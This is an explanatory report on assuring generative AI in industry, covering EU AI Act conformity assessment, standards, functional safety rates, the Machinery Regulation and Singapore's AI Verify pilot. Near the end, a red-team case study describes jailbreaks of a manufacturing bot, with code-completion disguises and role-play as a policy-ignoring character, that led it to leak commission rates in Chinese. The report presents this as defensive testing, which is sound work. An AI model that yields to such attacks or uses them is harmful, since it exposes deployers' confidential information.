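A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The provider of the waterworks' assistant could therefore avoid a new assessment for each update to the language model by planning for updates in the original assessment and specifying the tests that each must pass. This is sensible if the tests are good, but if they are weak, an update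 could make the assistant worse without anyone reopening the assessment.

There is a reasonable case for starting with self-assessment. The Act's recitals cite product certifiers' limited experience with this kind of risk, and compulsory outside checks by people who don't understand language models would add cost but little safety. The choice is also reversible. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* sets out that the Commission may extend notified-body checks to the other Annex III areas, taking into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. However, the Commission may have trouble judging internal control because providers keep most of the relevant evidence in their own files.

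### Where a notified body comes in

According to activeMind.legal's *Article 43*, the provider of a biometric system can choose whether to involve a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. If these don't exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must involve a notified body.

The notified body's procedure in Annex VII goes well beyond a management audit. The body assesses the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation for the particular AI system. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and can run tests itself if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory. It can see the training and test data where relevant, and may get access to the model itself if other ways of verifying compliance have failed. Afterwards it audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. Certificates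 for Annex III systems last up to four years.

For products such as lifts and medical devices, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the law covering that product and adds the AI requirements to it. Jacobs and colleagues found that these procedures vary widely, and that some include no audit of the quality management system. They also warned that the Commission's first draft of the Omnibus would have made that audit compulsory but dropped the rules on examining the AI system's technical documentation. The final law includes the audit, the documentation rules and surveillance. It therefore made this part of the Act stricter, although legislators had presented it as simplification.

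Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. More manufacturers could therefore need a notified body if those standards are delayed.

There may not be enough of these bodies. Member states were slow to set up the authorities that designate them, which is one of the Omnibus's stated reasons for the delay. Existing product-safety bodies that meet certain conditions may assess high-risk AI for a transitional period, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules start.

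A notified body's designation also covers only certain types of product and AI. The Omnibus introduced codes for these types, including a separate code for generative AI. A manufacturer should check its chosen body's codes in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies. European accreditors have recommended ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, as the basis for approving bodies that work under Annex VII, because these bodies assess technical documentation as well as quality management systems.

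The Commission's 2021 impact assessment, written before the Act reached its final form, estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. It put the user's cost of human oversight at €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These figures look low for a company that has no quality management system. A supporting study estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

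### Harmonised standards and EN 18286

In EU product law, harmonised standards turn phrases such as "accurate enough for its purpose" into criteria an engineer can check. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission then publishes references to them in the Official Journal. A provider that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses its own method must justify it.

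The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to *AI Act*, a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025.

Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the listing of the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October 2026. The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, including design control, testing procedures, data management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

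EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 overlap, but a certificate for one doesn't replace the other. EN 18286 is meant to ensure that providers' AI systems meet the Act, and only it brings a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company leave out measures such as incident reporting if it finds the risk tolerable, but EN 18286 doesn't.

That presumption does not cover whether an assistant is accurate, secure or easy to oversee, even if its provider follows EN 18286 perfectly. Those requirements need other standards, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) described the progress of those standards in July.

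| Draft | Subject | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public consultation |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public consultation |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public consultation |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Public consultation |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Revision after consultation |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission, consultation due in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission, consultation due in September |

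In October the European Parliament's researchers still described every standard except EN 18286 as under development. The risk management standard probably matters most to an industrial provider, since it could limit its freedom to choose a convenient threshold. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that legislators now also require the Commission to request joint standards, so that a company could satisfy the AI Act and its product law together.

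These standards will settle much of what the Act means in practice, so it matters who writes them. The standards bodies are private organisations, and companies can send employees to help draft rules the companies will later follow. Outsiders often struggle to see who argued for what. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this with the Commission on 27 November. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU institutions but cannot force them to act.

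Researchers had already tried a faster way to measure compliance with the Act. In October 2024 a team from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, which translates the Act's broad requirements into technical ones and matches them with existing benchmarks for language models. The team tested 12 models and found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. It also found that the benchmarks for some of these areas were poor.

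COMPL-AI showed that much of the Act can become a test, but its scores carry no presumption of conformity. They also describe a model, while the high-risk requirements apply to the complete system. For general-purpose models, the Commission instead backed a code of practice, which doesn't create a presumption either. (Article 55 places further duties on the providers of the largest models.)

### The delay and its critics

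The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. According to Cooley, a law firm, the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to postpone both dates, and the proposal was finally adopted on 29 June 2026. The rules were delayed by 16 months for Annex III systems and by 12 months for AI in products.

The official reasons for the delay are a lack of standards, guidance and national authorities. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. This argument has some merit, because a provider that had to comply in August 2026 would have had no harmonised standard to follow, and regulators in different countries might have judged the same system differently.

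In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions attacked the wider package of digital reforms as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. It is also fair to object that standards were never a legal precondition, since the Act allows providers to show compliance by other means, and that postponement rewards an industry whose own experts help to write the late standards. Because the new dates are fixed, the same problem will return if the remaining standards are late again.

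The grace period has the largest practical effect. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The recitals extend this to new units of the same type and model, if the design is unchanged. A company that sells its first waterworks assistant in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that design for years without a conformity assessment, while a competitor entering the market two months later would need one before its first sale.

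It is unclear which changes to a generative AI system will count as significant. Replacing the language model seems to qualify, while a small update from the supplier may not, and a regulator will have to decide which changes in between count. Systems intended for public authorities have a deadline of 2 August 2030 whether or not they change. Private buyers have no such deadline and would have to require the assessment in their purchase contracts.

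## Functional safety: generative AI in machinery and plant

The AI Act leaves the safety of most industrial machines to older rules, and engineers who work under those rules are used to stating how often a safeguard may fail. Their discipline is functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) takes this definition from IEC 61508, the field's basic international standard.

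### Safety functions and how often they may fail

A metal press may have a light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening where the operator feeds in sheets. If a hand breaks a beam, the press stops. This is a safety function, which brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when there is a risk of a particular hazardous event. It works only if the sensor, logic and brake all work.

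Engineers call it a dangerous failure when a press keeps moving after a hand breaks the light beam. A press that stops for no reason has also failed, but the factory loses only some production.

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The more risk a function has to remove, the higher the level it needs. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the standard limits the average rate of dangerous failures per hour.

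| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours needed to support that limit by testing alone | The same, for one machine running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |

These rates are far below the error rates in typical language model tests. The manufacturer's assistant got 8 out of 500 answers wrong. If technicians asked it one question an hour, and only one wrong answer in a hundred was dangerous, its rate of dangerous errors would still be 16 times the SIL 1 limit.

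### Three million hours without a failure

The last two columns of the table take the 3/*n* rule for failure-free answers and apply it to hours of operation. Suppose each hour carries a chance *p* of a dangerous failure. The chance of *n* hours without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures in *n* hours can set the upper limit on *p* at the value that would make such a run only 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Supporting a rate below one dangerous failure in a million hours therefore requires about three million failure-free hours.

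A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. A system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One with a true failure rate of exactly one per million hours has only a 5% chance of running three million hours without a failure. A system ten times better will still fail the test about one time in four.

In theory, running many copies at once shortens the test. A thousand copies would accumulate three million hours in 125 days. But pooling the hours assumes that they are independent, that the system stays the same throughout, and that test conditions match those in service.

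Copies of one language model share the same weaknesses, so a thousand shifts without incident across those copies are not independent trials. Hours of normal operation also reveal little about how the model would behave during a flood or a botched restart. Someone must also detect every dangerous failure, which requires what ISO/IEC calls a test oracle, a source of information for deciding whether a test has passed.

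A model update breaks the second assumption. The accumulated test hours apply only to the old model, and nobody can tell from the outside whether the new one behaves as well in the rare cases that matter. Testing must therefore restart from zero unless engineers can show that the change couldn't have affected the safety function. They can sometimes show this for a conventional program by tracing which lines changed, but retraining can alter a language model's answers on any subject, so there is no comparable way to limit the retest. If the supplier updates its model every three months, even the test with a thousand copies will never finish.

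For safeguards that act less than once a year, IEC 61508 limits failures per demand instead. SIL 2 then requires fewer than one failure per 100 demands, and 300 demands without a failure would support that figure. A tester could run a language model through 300 simulated emergencies in an afternoon, but it is still hard to show that the emergencies are independent and resemble real ones.

Engineers rarely rely on such tests alone, even for conventional equipment. They calculate hardware failure rates from component data. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and will recur until someone changes the design or procedure. Engineers therefore control them through precise specifications, reviews and disciplined development. ISO/IEC points out that machine learning depends less on specifications and more on data. Nobody has specified the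 correct output for every question a technician might type, so the safety argument for a language model has to rely more on testing, although testing is least able to support it at these failure rates.

### How engineers respond

The simplest response is to keep generative AI out of the safety function, so that a press, for example, still relies on its light curtain. This matches current practice as CISA describes it. CISA uses the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing industrial networks into levels. Predictive machine learning typically runs at levels 0 to 3, from the sensors up to site-wide supervision. Language models typically run on the business networks at levels 4 and 5, sometimes using data exported from the plant.

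If the model does need to influence a machine, engineers can put a conventional protective layer around it. For example, a simple controller could reject any pressure setting above 10 bar, whatever the model requests. Engineers can then focus the proof of safety on the controller, which has a short specification and which they know how to assess. TR 5469 covers this use of AI and includes guidance on supervisory functions that hold a system within safe limits.

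A protective layer only guards against hazards that somebody has thought of. A command to run a pump at normal speed stays within every speed limit, but if the pump is open for repair, running it could sever a technician's fingers. That hazard needs its own safeguard, such as a lock on the power supply that the model can't release.

An unreliable model can also raise the accident rate by triggering a protective layer too often. Suppose a pressure cut-out fails on one demand in 1,000, and the old control system needed it once every ten years. An accident would then happen about once in 10,000 years. If a language model commands a dangerous pressure every week, an accident would happen about every 19 years with the same cut-out. This calculation assumes that each demand is independent. Broken hardware tends to stay broken, so the real increase is smaller, though still large. A manufacturer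 therefore can't ignore the model's error rate, even with a good safeguard in place.

Engineers can also limit the model to giving advice, as the manufacturer has done with its maintenance assistant. A person then decides whether to act on that advice, but the person's reliability is hard to measure and may decline. CISA warns that operators who depend on AI can miss critical safety information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skills they need to run equipment without it.

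### TR 5469 and its successor

ISO/IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024. It is a technical report, so it provides information but contains no requirements that a product could meet or fail. India adopted it word for word as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), without adding requirements.

According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and in some of them its use is "explicitly forbidden". TR 5469 therefore proposes classifying each case by how far existing standards can cover the AI technology and how much the AI affects the system's final behaviour. Where compliance with existing standards cannot be shown directly, it suggests choosing the properties the system needs and deriving acceptance criteria for each stage of its construction.

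The report's list of obstacles to verification fits language models well. There may be no specification written in advance, test coverage is limited, and behaviour can be unpredictable or drift over time. According to the report, the behaviour of models that keep changing "progressively moves away from the rigorously tested" version.

For the maintenance assistant, the most important limit is the scope of TR 5469, the field's main document on AI. IEC 61508 sets out three steps for reducing risk, in order of priority: design the hazard out, add guards and protective devices, and give users information. TR 5469 covers AI in the second step and expressly offers no method for AI in the other two. It therefore offers no method for assessing an assistant that only tells technicians what the manual prescribes, because such an assistant belongs to the third step.

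ISO/IEC is now turning the report into a specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, the series applies to all types of AI unless the text specifies otherwise, with extra detail on machine learning. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when a comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If a supplier advertises conformity with TS 22440, a buyer should ask which part and which draft it means.

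### When a machine needs a notified body

In the EU, the legal requirements for machines will soon come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories for which a third-party assessment is compulsory. Two of them concern AI:

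- safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour";
- machinery with such systems built in, in respect of those systems only.

The manufacturer can choose whether a notified body examines the design and approves it as a type, approves and monitors the manufacturer's full quality system, or verifies each unit individually.

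The law does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that the term covers most machine learning, including models that stop learning before sale, because their unpredictability comes from training. The regulation's wording gives some support to a narrower reading. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise later from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour, which makes most sense for a system that keeps changing in use. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, manufacturers whose models stop learning before sale must choose an interpretation and be able to justify it.

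Suppose a press maker replaces the light curtain with a camera and a trained model that recognises hands. On the broad reading, a notified body must assess the camera because it uses machine learning. On the narrow reading, the camera still falls into a separate category for devices that detect people. The maker may assess such a device itself only if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. If the standards don't yet cover trained models, a notified body must assess the camera on this reading too. The dispute matters more for safety software outside the listed categories, which the maker could assess alone on the narrow reading.

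The regulation also requires that errors in the logic of any control system must not lead to hazardous situations. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could be hazardous, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. These requirements are strict but include no failure rates, which machine builders usually take from standards such as ISO 13849 and IEC 62061.

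### What the Omnibus changed for machinery

Without the Digital Omnibus, a machine with high-risk AI would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the full requirements of the AI Act. The Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed most of that overlap. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament had wanted to do the same for all the product laws in question, but the final text did so only for machinery.

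The AI Act's requirements will still reach machinery through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write them into that regulation, including those on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act and get the same presumption of conformity.

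The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply for about a year and a half without its AI additions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes. The Omnibus also left the list of machines that need a notified body unchanged, so the dispute over "self-evolving" continues. The dispute now matters more because the coming requirements will cover only AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and AI in a product is high-risk only if the law governing that product requires a third-party assessment. A safety component that does not need a notified body could therefore fall outside the new AI requirements too.

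Member states may also set up national schemes for testing high-risk machinery AI in real conditions before it is sold. Such tests could help meet the demand for evidence from the setting where the machinery is used, which a laboratory can rarely supply.

### Test facilities for factory AI

The EU already subsidises places where companies can try out AI on real equipment. LNE, the French testing laboratory, describes four networks of testing and experimentation facilities, for farming and food, healthcare, manufacturing, and cities. Their services include simulation, trials in physical environments, cybersecurity tests, and help with writing an evaluation plan and preparing for the AI Act.

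The manufacturing network is AI-MATTERS. FBK's *AI for manufacturing* (2026), from an Italian research institute in the network, lists machine vision for quality control, predictive maintenance and digital twins (software replicas of equipment) among its areas. In FBK's example, the company Robotizr wanted to make its platform for programming industrial robots more reliable. FBK applied formal verification, which proves mathematically that software has certain properties, and reports that the validated platform can prevent operational errors. This shows what the network can do for conventional robot software. Formally verifying a language model's answers would be much harder, because someone would first have to define a correct answer mathematically.

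Prices depend on the customer and the site. *TEF* (Barbieri, 2025), a listing by an FBK business developer, offered start-ups and small and medium-sized companies free access. An application form from CIIRC (2024), a Czech partner, instead mentions a discount and possible co-payment according to a price list. Typically half of the discount counts as small-scale state aid, which EU law caps for each company. A European Commission planning workshop assumed that larger companies would pay the list price. According to LNE, the subsidy is only for small and medium-sized, privately owned companies based in the EU whose product is at least a working prototype. A large pump manufacturer would probably pay in full, while the small integrator that built its assistant might qualify for the subsidy.

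Published results are mostly individual cases. CIIRC's form lists what the network may ask customers to report, such as new AI installations and start-ups, links between integrators and users, and satisfaction. These measures are reasonable for an innovation programme, but none would show whether the tested products injure fewer people.

A trial at such a facility also can't demonstrate the failure rates in the SIL table. Even if a system runs continuously for four weeks (672 hours) without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in about 220 hours. The trial is more useful for finding unexpected problems, such as a microphone that can't pick up a technician's voice over a compressor.

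### Letting the assistant change settings

Suppose the manufacturer now wants its maintenance assistant to change pump settings as well as answer questions. The technician would type "reduce the outlet pressure for the seal test", and the assistant would lower it. The safety argument depends on what the assistant may change.

| What the assistant may do | What protects people from a wrong output | What the manufacturer needs to show |
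|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | The technician's judgement and the pump's existing safeguards | How often answers are wrong, and whether technicians notice |
| Propose a setting for the technician to confirm | The same, unless confirming becomes a habit | How often technicians accept errors that testers plant |
| Change settings within fixed limits | A conventional controller and interlocks | That the limits are safe in every operating state, and that the assistant can't alter them |
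| Change the safety limits themselves | Only the model | A failure rate that nobody can currently demonstrate for a language model |

The manufacturer should rule out the last of these, an assistant that can change a safety limit. The European Union's Machinery Regulation prohibits changes to settings where those changes could create a hazard, and such an assistant is part of the safety function. It might therefore also need assessment by a notified body, depending on how "self-evolving" is interpreted.

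Letting the assistant change settings within fixed limits is more realistic, but it takes more work than programming a maximum value. If the pump can handle 10 bar and a temporary hose only 7, a setting of 9 is within the pump's limit but will burst the hose. The risk assessment therefore has to cover each state the equipment can be in, including maintenance, when covers are off and people are close. It also has to consider how often the assistant will send an unsafe setting, since the controller has to block each one.

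An assistant that works behind such a controller does not itself perform a safety function, so its machine learning alone would not require assessment by a notified body. An ordinary industrial pump isn't on the regulation's list either. The manufacturer could therefore assess the whole arrangement itself, and no outsider would have to check that the limits are right. A cautious customer could ask for an independent functional safety assessment of the controller and interlocks, which existing firms know how to provide.

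The legal position is different if a plant adds this feature to pumps it already owns. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change that the original manufacturer did not plan can count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and if it also requires either new protective devices that involve altering the existing safety controls or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. The plant would then take on the manufacturer's duties for the modified pump, including the conformity assessment. It probably avoids these duties if the existing safeguards already protect against every error the assistant could make, but it needs a documented risk assessment to show this.

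Write access also makes a bad update more serious, because the assistant can then send bad settings to every connected pump within minutes. When the assistant only gives advice, a bad update produces bad answers, and a technician may catch some of them. The manufacturer could use a contract to keep the model version fixed and, whenever the version does change, limit the assistant to advice until the new version has passed the same tests on the same equipment.

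## Singapore's AI Verify: outside testers on live applications

To retest its assistant after every model change, a manufacturer needs test questions, a way to mark the answers, and people who know how to run the tests. Singapore's government has built free software for such testing and has persuaded companies to let outside specialists test applications they already use. It does most of this work through the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, set up in 2023. The foundation's members, about 200 in all, include Google, Microsoft and Resaro, one of the testing firms.

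### AI Verify and Project Moonshot

AI Verify consists of a checklist and a software toolkit. An organisation uses the checklist to review its own processes against 11 principles, such as transparency, accountability and fairness. One item is whether the organisation regularly tests for safety and possible harms. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would look for similar evidence, but a company can fill in the checklist without an auditor.

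The AI Verify Foundation offers three technical tests for what it calls traditional AI, covering fairness, explainability and robustness. These tests suit a model that predicts when a bearing will wear out, because a program can compare the predicted date with the real one. An assistant that writes sentences can give many different correct answers, so it needs other tests.

Project Moonshot, released in 2024, tests language models and the applications built on them. It runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with a scoring rule, and automated red teaming, in which one model is used to make another fail. The attacking model writes a prompt, scores the reply and rewrites the prompt, often many times. Moonshot then produces a report in a standard format.

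AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* walks through a test for data disclosure, meaning the release of confidential information:

1. The user connects Moonshot to the application and enters an access key.
2. The user selects the data disclosure test.
3. This test needs a language model to judge the answers. The guide uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which needs its own key.
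4. The user names the run, chooses how many prompts to send and starts it.
5. Moonshot calculates a score and turns it into a grade from A to E. The user can download a report or a more detailed data file.

A small integrator could manage this without hiring anyone. But the grade depends on the user's choices, including the number of prompts, and an A from 30 prompts is much weaker evidence than an A from 1,000. The prompts are also generic. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) warns that public benchmarks don't cover data leakage well, because what can leak depends on which records and documents an application can reach. An A would therefore be weak evidence that the maintenance assistant protects the manufacturer's own drawings. A test that the manufacturer runs itself is also only a first-party check, however good the software is.

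### Seventeen applications and sixteen testers

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) sets out the rules. Each application had to use at least one language model or multimodal model, and it had to be live or being prepared to go live. The tests had to be technical rather than process audits, and had to cover the whole application, not just its model. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

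Seventeen deployers and 16 testing firms took part. About half were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the US. The deployers included banks, an insurer, a hospital, an airport and a manufacturer. Nine of the applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served staff and five served the public. Fifteen summarised documents, and 13 answered questions using documents they had retrieved, as the maintenance assistant does.

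The pairs found it hard to decide what to test. Martin Saerbeck of Aiquris, one of the testing firms, called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part". Some pairs started from a long published list of risks and rated each one for their application. Others started from what would hurt the deployer or its users, which was quicker, but they might later have to justify their choice to a regulator. Most deployers worried first about accuracy, then about compliance with their sector's rules and about harmful content.

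They then had to turn each worry into something measurable.

| Application | Worry | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tookitaki's assistant for money-laundering investigators | Wrong facts in a case summary | Whether amounts, dates, names and critical instructions are present and correct |
| Changi Airport's visitor chatbot | Refusing legitimate questions | Share of refused requests that it should have answered |
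| Standard Chartered's writer of client emails | Unstable drafts | Similarity between drafts written from the same inputs |
| MIND Interview's screening of job candidates | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together |

Tookitaki's measure would carry over well to maintenance, with torque values in place of amounts and safety steps as the critical instructions.

### Too little test data

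Thirteen of the 17 pairs struggled to find or create suitable test data. Only five used ready-made benchmarks, mostly for general risks such as toxic content or insecure code. Ten simulated unusual situations, nine built a test set for their own application, and seven tried adversarial attacks. Many pairs combined methods. Even Changi General Hospital, which had historical patient records, needed people to annotate them afresh before a program could use them.

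Testers can get round the shortage by having a language model write the questions. Verify AI did this for an insurer's road safety chatbot, using the document from which the chatbot draws its answers. This costs little, but a question written from a manual tends to use the manual's vocabulary, whereas a technician may type "pump screaming again, same as Tuesday". A test set without such questions will probably make the search look better than it is.

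Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, because they had spent much of their time deciding what to test. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 answers without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, which may be good enough for a chatbot that gives directions to a boarding gate.

The published guidance underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. In a guest article in the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, one of the testers, writes that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes approximately 10,000 prompts. IMDA repeats the figure in the Starter Kit. But if a failure occurs once in 10,000 prompts, a test of 10,000 independent prompts has about a 37% chance of missing it. Cutting that chance to 0.01% takes about 92,000 prompts, roughly nine times the published figure.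 The higher number strengthens Mohiuddin's broader point that brute-force testing for rare failures is impractical.

### A manufacturer's knowledge bot

The closest match to the maintenance assistant appears in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* as "Industrial Manual Translation and Q&A". The foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) describes the test. The unnamed deployer makes complex components for technology products. Its staff use the bot in English and Chinese to look up specifications and troubleshoot problems. The company built it on Mistral-7B, a small open model, extended the model's Chinese vocabulary and connected it to a search of internal documents.

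Vulcan, the tester, treated the bot as a black box and sent it more than 1,600 test cases, split about evenly between the two languages. Vulcan used 28 attack strategies to try to make the bot reveal its hidden instructions or confidential business information, or write something harmful. A language model marked each reply and passed it if the bot had not complied with the attack.

In one example, Vulcan disguised a request for internal sales commission rates as a piece of code to complete. The bot refused in English, but in Chinese it listed the rates, with a note not to tell clients. Overall, attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in Chinese as in English. The most effective approach was to ask the bot to play a character who ignores company policy.

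The case study does not give the underlying rates, so "nearly twice" could mean 4% against 2%, which a company might accept for an internal tool, or 80% against 40%, which it should not accept. The comparison is still a good reason for a manufacturer to test in every language its technicians use.

Accuracy matters more for maintenance. To check it, Vulcan's staff and the manufacturer's bilingual product specialists marked a separate set of answers against the company's own list of technical terms. The marking focused on whether product terminology was accurate and consistent, so it could miss an answer that used every term correctly but recommended the wrong repair. The case study gives no results for this part.

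The testing also caused a short outage. Vulcan sent requests so quickly that they triggered the manufacturer's protection against denial-of-service attacks, which shut down the connection to the bot. A factory whose technicians depend on an assistant would do better to test a separate copy.

### Scoring a translated manual

Another pair tested a tool that translates whole documents while keeping their layout, which is useful for technical manuals. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025), the testing firm AIDX used 997 sentences from FLORES+, a public benchmark, in eight languages. It scored the translations with BLEU, which counts the runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation, and with a second measure that compares meaning, and people reviewed a sample.

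AIDX found that BLEU could give a low score to a good translation. For a safety manual, a high score for a wrong translation is worse. If the reference is "Do not open the valve while the pump is running" and the tool leaves out "not", every remaining word matches, and the standard formula gives about 0.80 out of 1. "Keep the valve shut until the pump has stopped" is safe but scores 0, because it shares no run of three words with the reference. Measures of meaning can also rate an instruction and its negation as similar, because both are about the same valve and pump.

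The pair also lacked reliable reference translations for specialised technical terms. A manufacturer would probably have to make its own, starting with the warnings. Computing was cheap, with the items in the case study adding up to 520 Singapore dollars, but the testers did not charge for their experts' time, which would usually be the larger expense.

### Testing inside the application

Testing only an application's final answers can show that it fails but not why. At Changi General Hospital, a language model extracts key facts from patients' medical reports and recommends a follow-up schedule based on medical guidelines. The original plan was to compare its final output with a doctor's. SoftServe, the tester, also compared the extracted facts with a correct list, then used ordinary code to run those facts through the guidelines' decision tree and see which recommendation they implied.

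The first check shows whether the model has misread the number of polyps. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the fault lies in a later step. Neither check needs a language model as judge, but they take extra work and require access to the inside of the application, which some testers in the pilot couldn't get.

For the maintenance assistant, the search is the step to check. IMDA compares such applications to a student in an open-book exam, who can open the wrong chapter or misread the right one. To test for the first problem, an expert records which page should answer each question, and a program checks whether the search found it. To test for the second, the tester checks each statement in the answer against the retrieved page. This is a test of the answer's grounding, also called faithfulness.

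A high grounding score can be dangerously misleading if nobody tests whether the search finds the right source. The assistant's wrong torque value for the pump cover would get a perfect score because it was quoted correctly from the page for a larger pump. The groundedness scores that Pulse and colleagues reported for their factory assistant have the same weakness.

KnowOrNot, a free tool from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, could be used for a further test. It builds questions from a set of documents, removes the information needed to answer each one, and checks whether the application still answers. For example, a manufacturer could remove the page for one pump and ask for that pump's torque values. The assistant should say that it can't find them. If it gives another model's values instead, the manufacturer can catch the fault before technicians encounter it.

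These checks still examine only a model's outputs, not its internal workings, so they can't rule out that the model has hidden aims.

### How one model marks another

Specialists can mark a few hundred answers by hand, but not tens of thousands. Most testers in the pilot therefore used model-based grading, in which one language model judges the outputs of another. (The main report gives the number of applications as 14 in one place and 13 in another.)

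The tester sets up a judge by writing an instruction that contains the question, the application's answer, the criterion and the form the verdict should take. Including a reference answer or the relevant manual page usually helps. The instruction might tell the judge to fail any answer that leaves out a safety step on the page, and to name the missing step. In the main report, Shahul E.S. of Ragas, which makes evaluation software, advises testers to judge only one to three qualities per answer. Testers should also collect a reason with every verdict, since "fail" alone doesn't help anyone fix the problem.

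The faithfulness criterion needs careful wording, because a judge could check that the manual supports a statement or only that the manual doesn't contradict it. An invented torque value for a bolt that the manual never mentions would pass the second check but not the first.

Long answers are easier to judge when the judge splits them into separate claims and checks each one. Suppose the manual prescribes four steps: cut the power, lock the switch, release the pressure, and tighten the bolts to 60 newton-metres. The assistant gives three of them correctly but leaves out locking the switch. The answer's precision, the share of its claims that are correct, is 3 out of 3. Its completeness, the share of the required claims it contains, is 3 out of 4.

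IMDA suggests that a question-answering application may prioritise precision, because users can ask again if an answer is incomplete. This is bad advice in a workshop, because a technician who doesn't know that a step is missing has no reason to ask about it. An average score can also hide the problem, since 75% may look acceptable even when following the answer could electrocute someone. A manufacturer should fail any answer that omits a safety-critical step, regardless of how the rest scores.

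The tester then has to check whether the judge's verdicts are reliable, a step called calibration. Experts mark a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the tester compares the two sets, looks into the disagreements and rewrites the judge's instruction. The tester should then repeat the comparison on a fresh sample, because the new wording may fit only the old examples.

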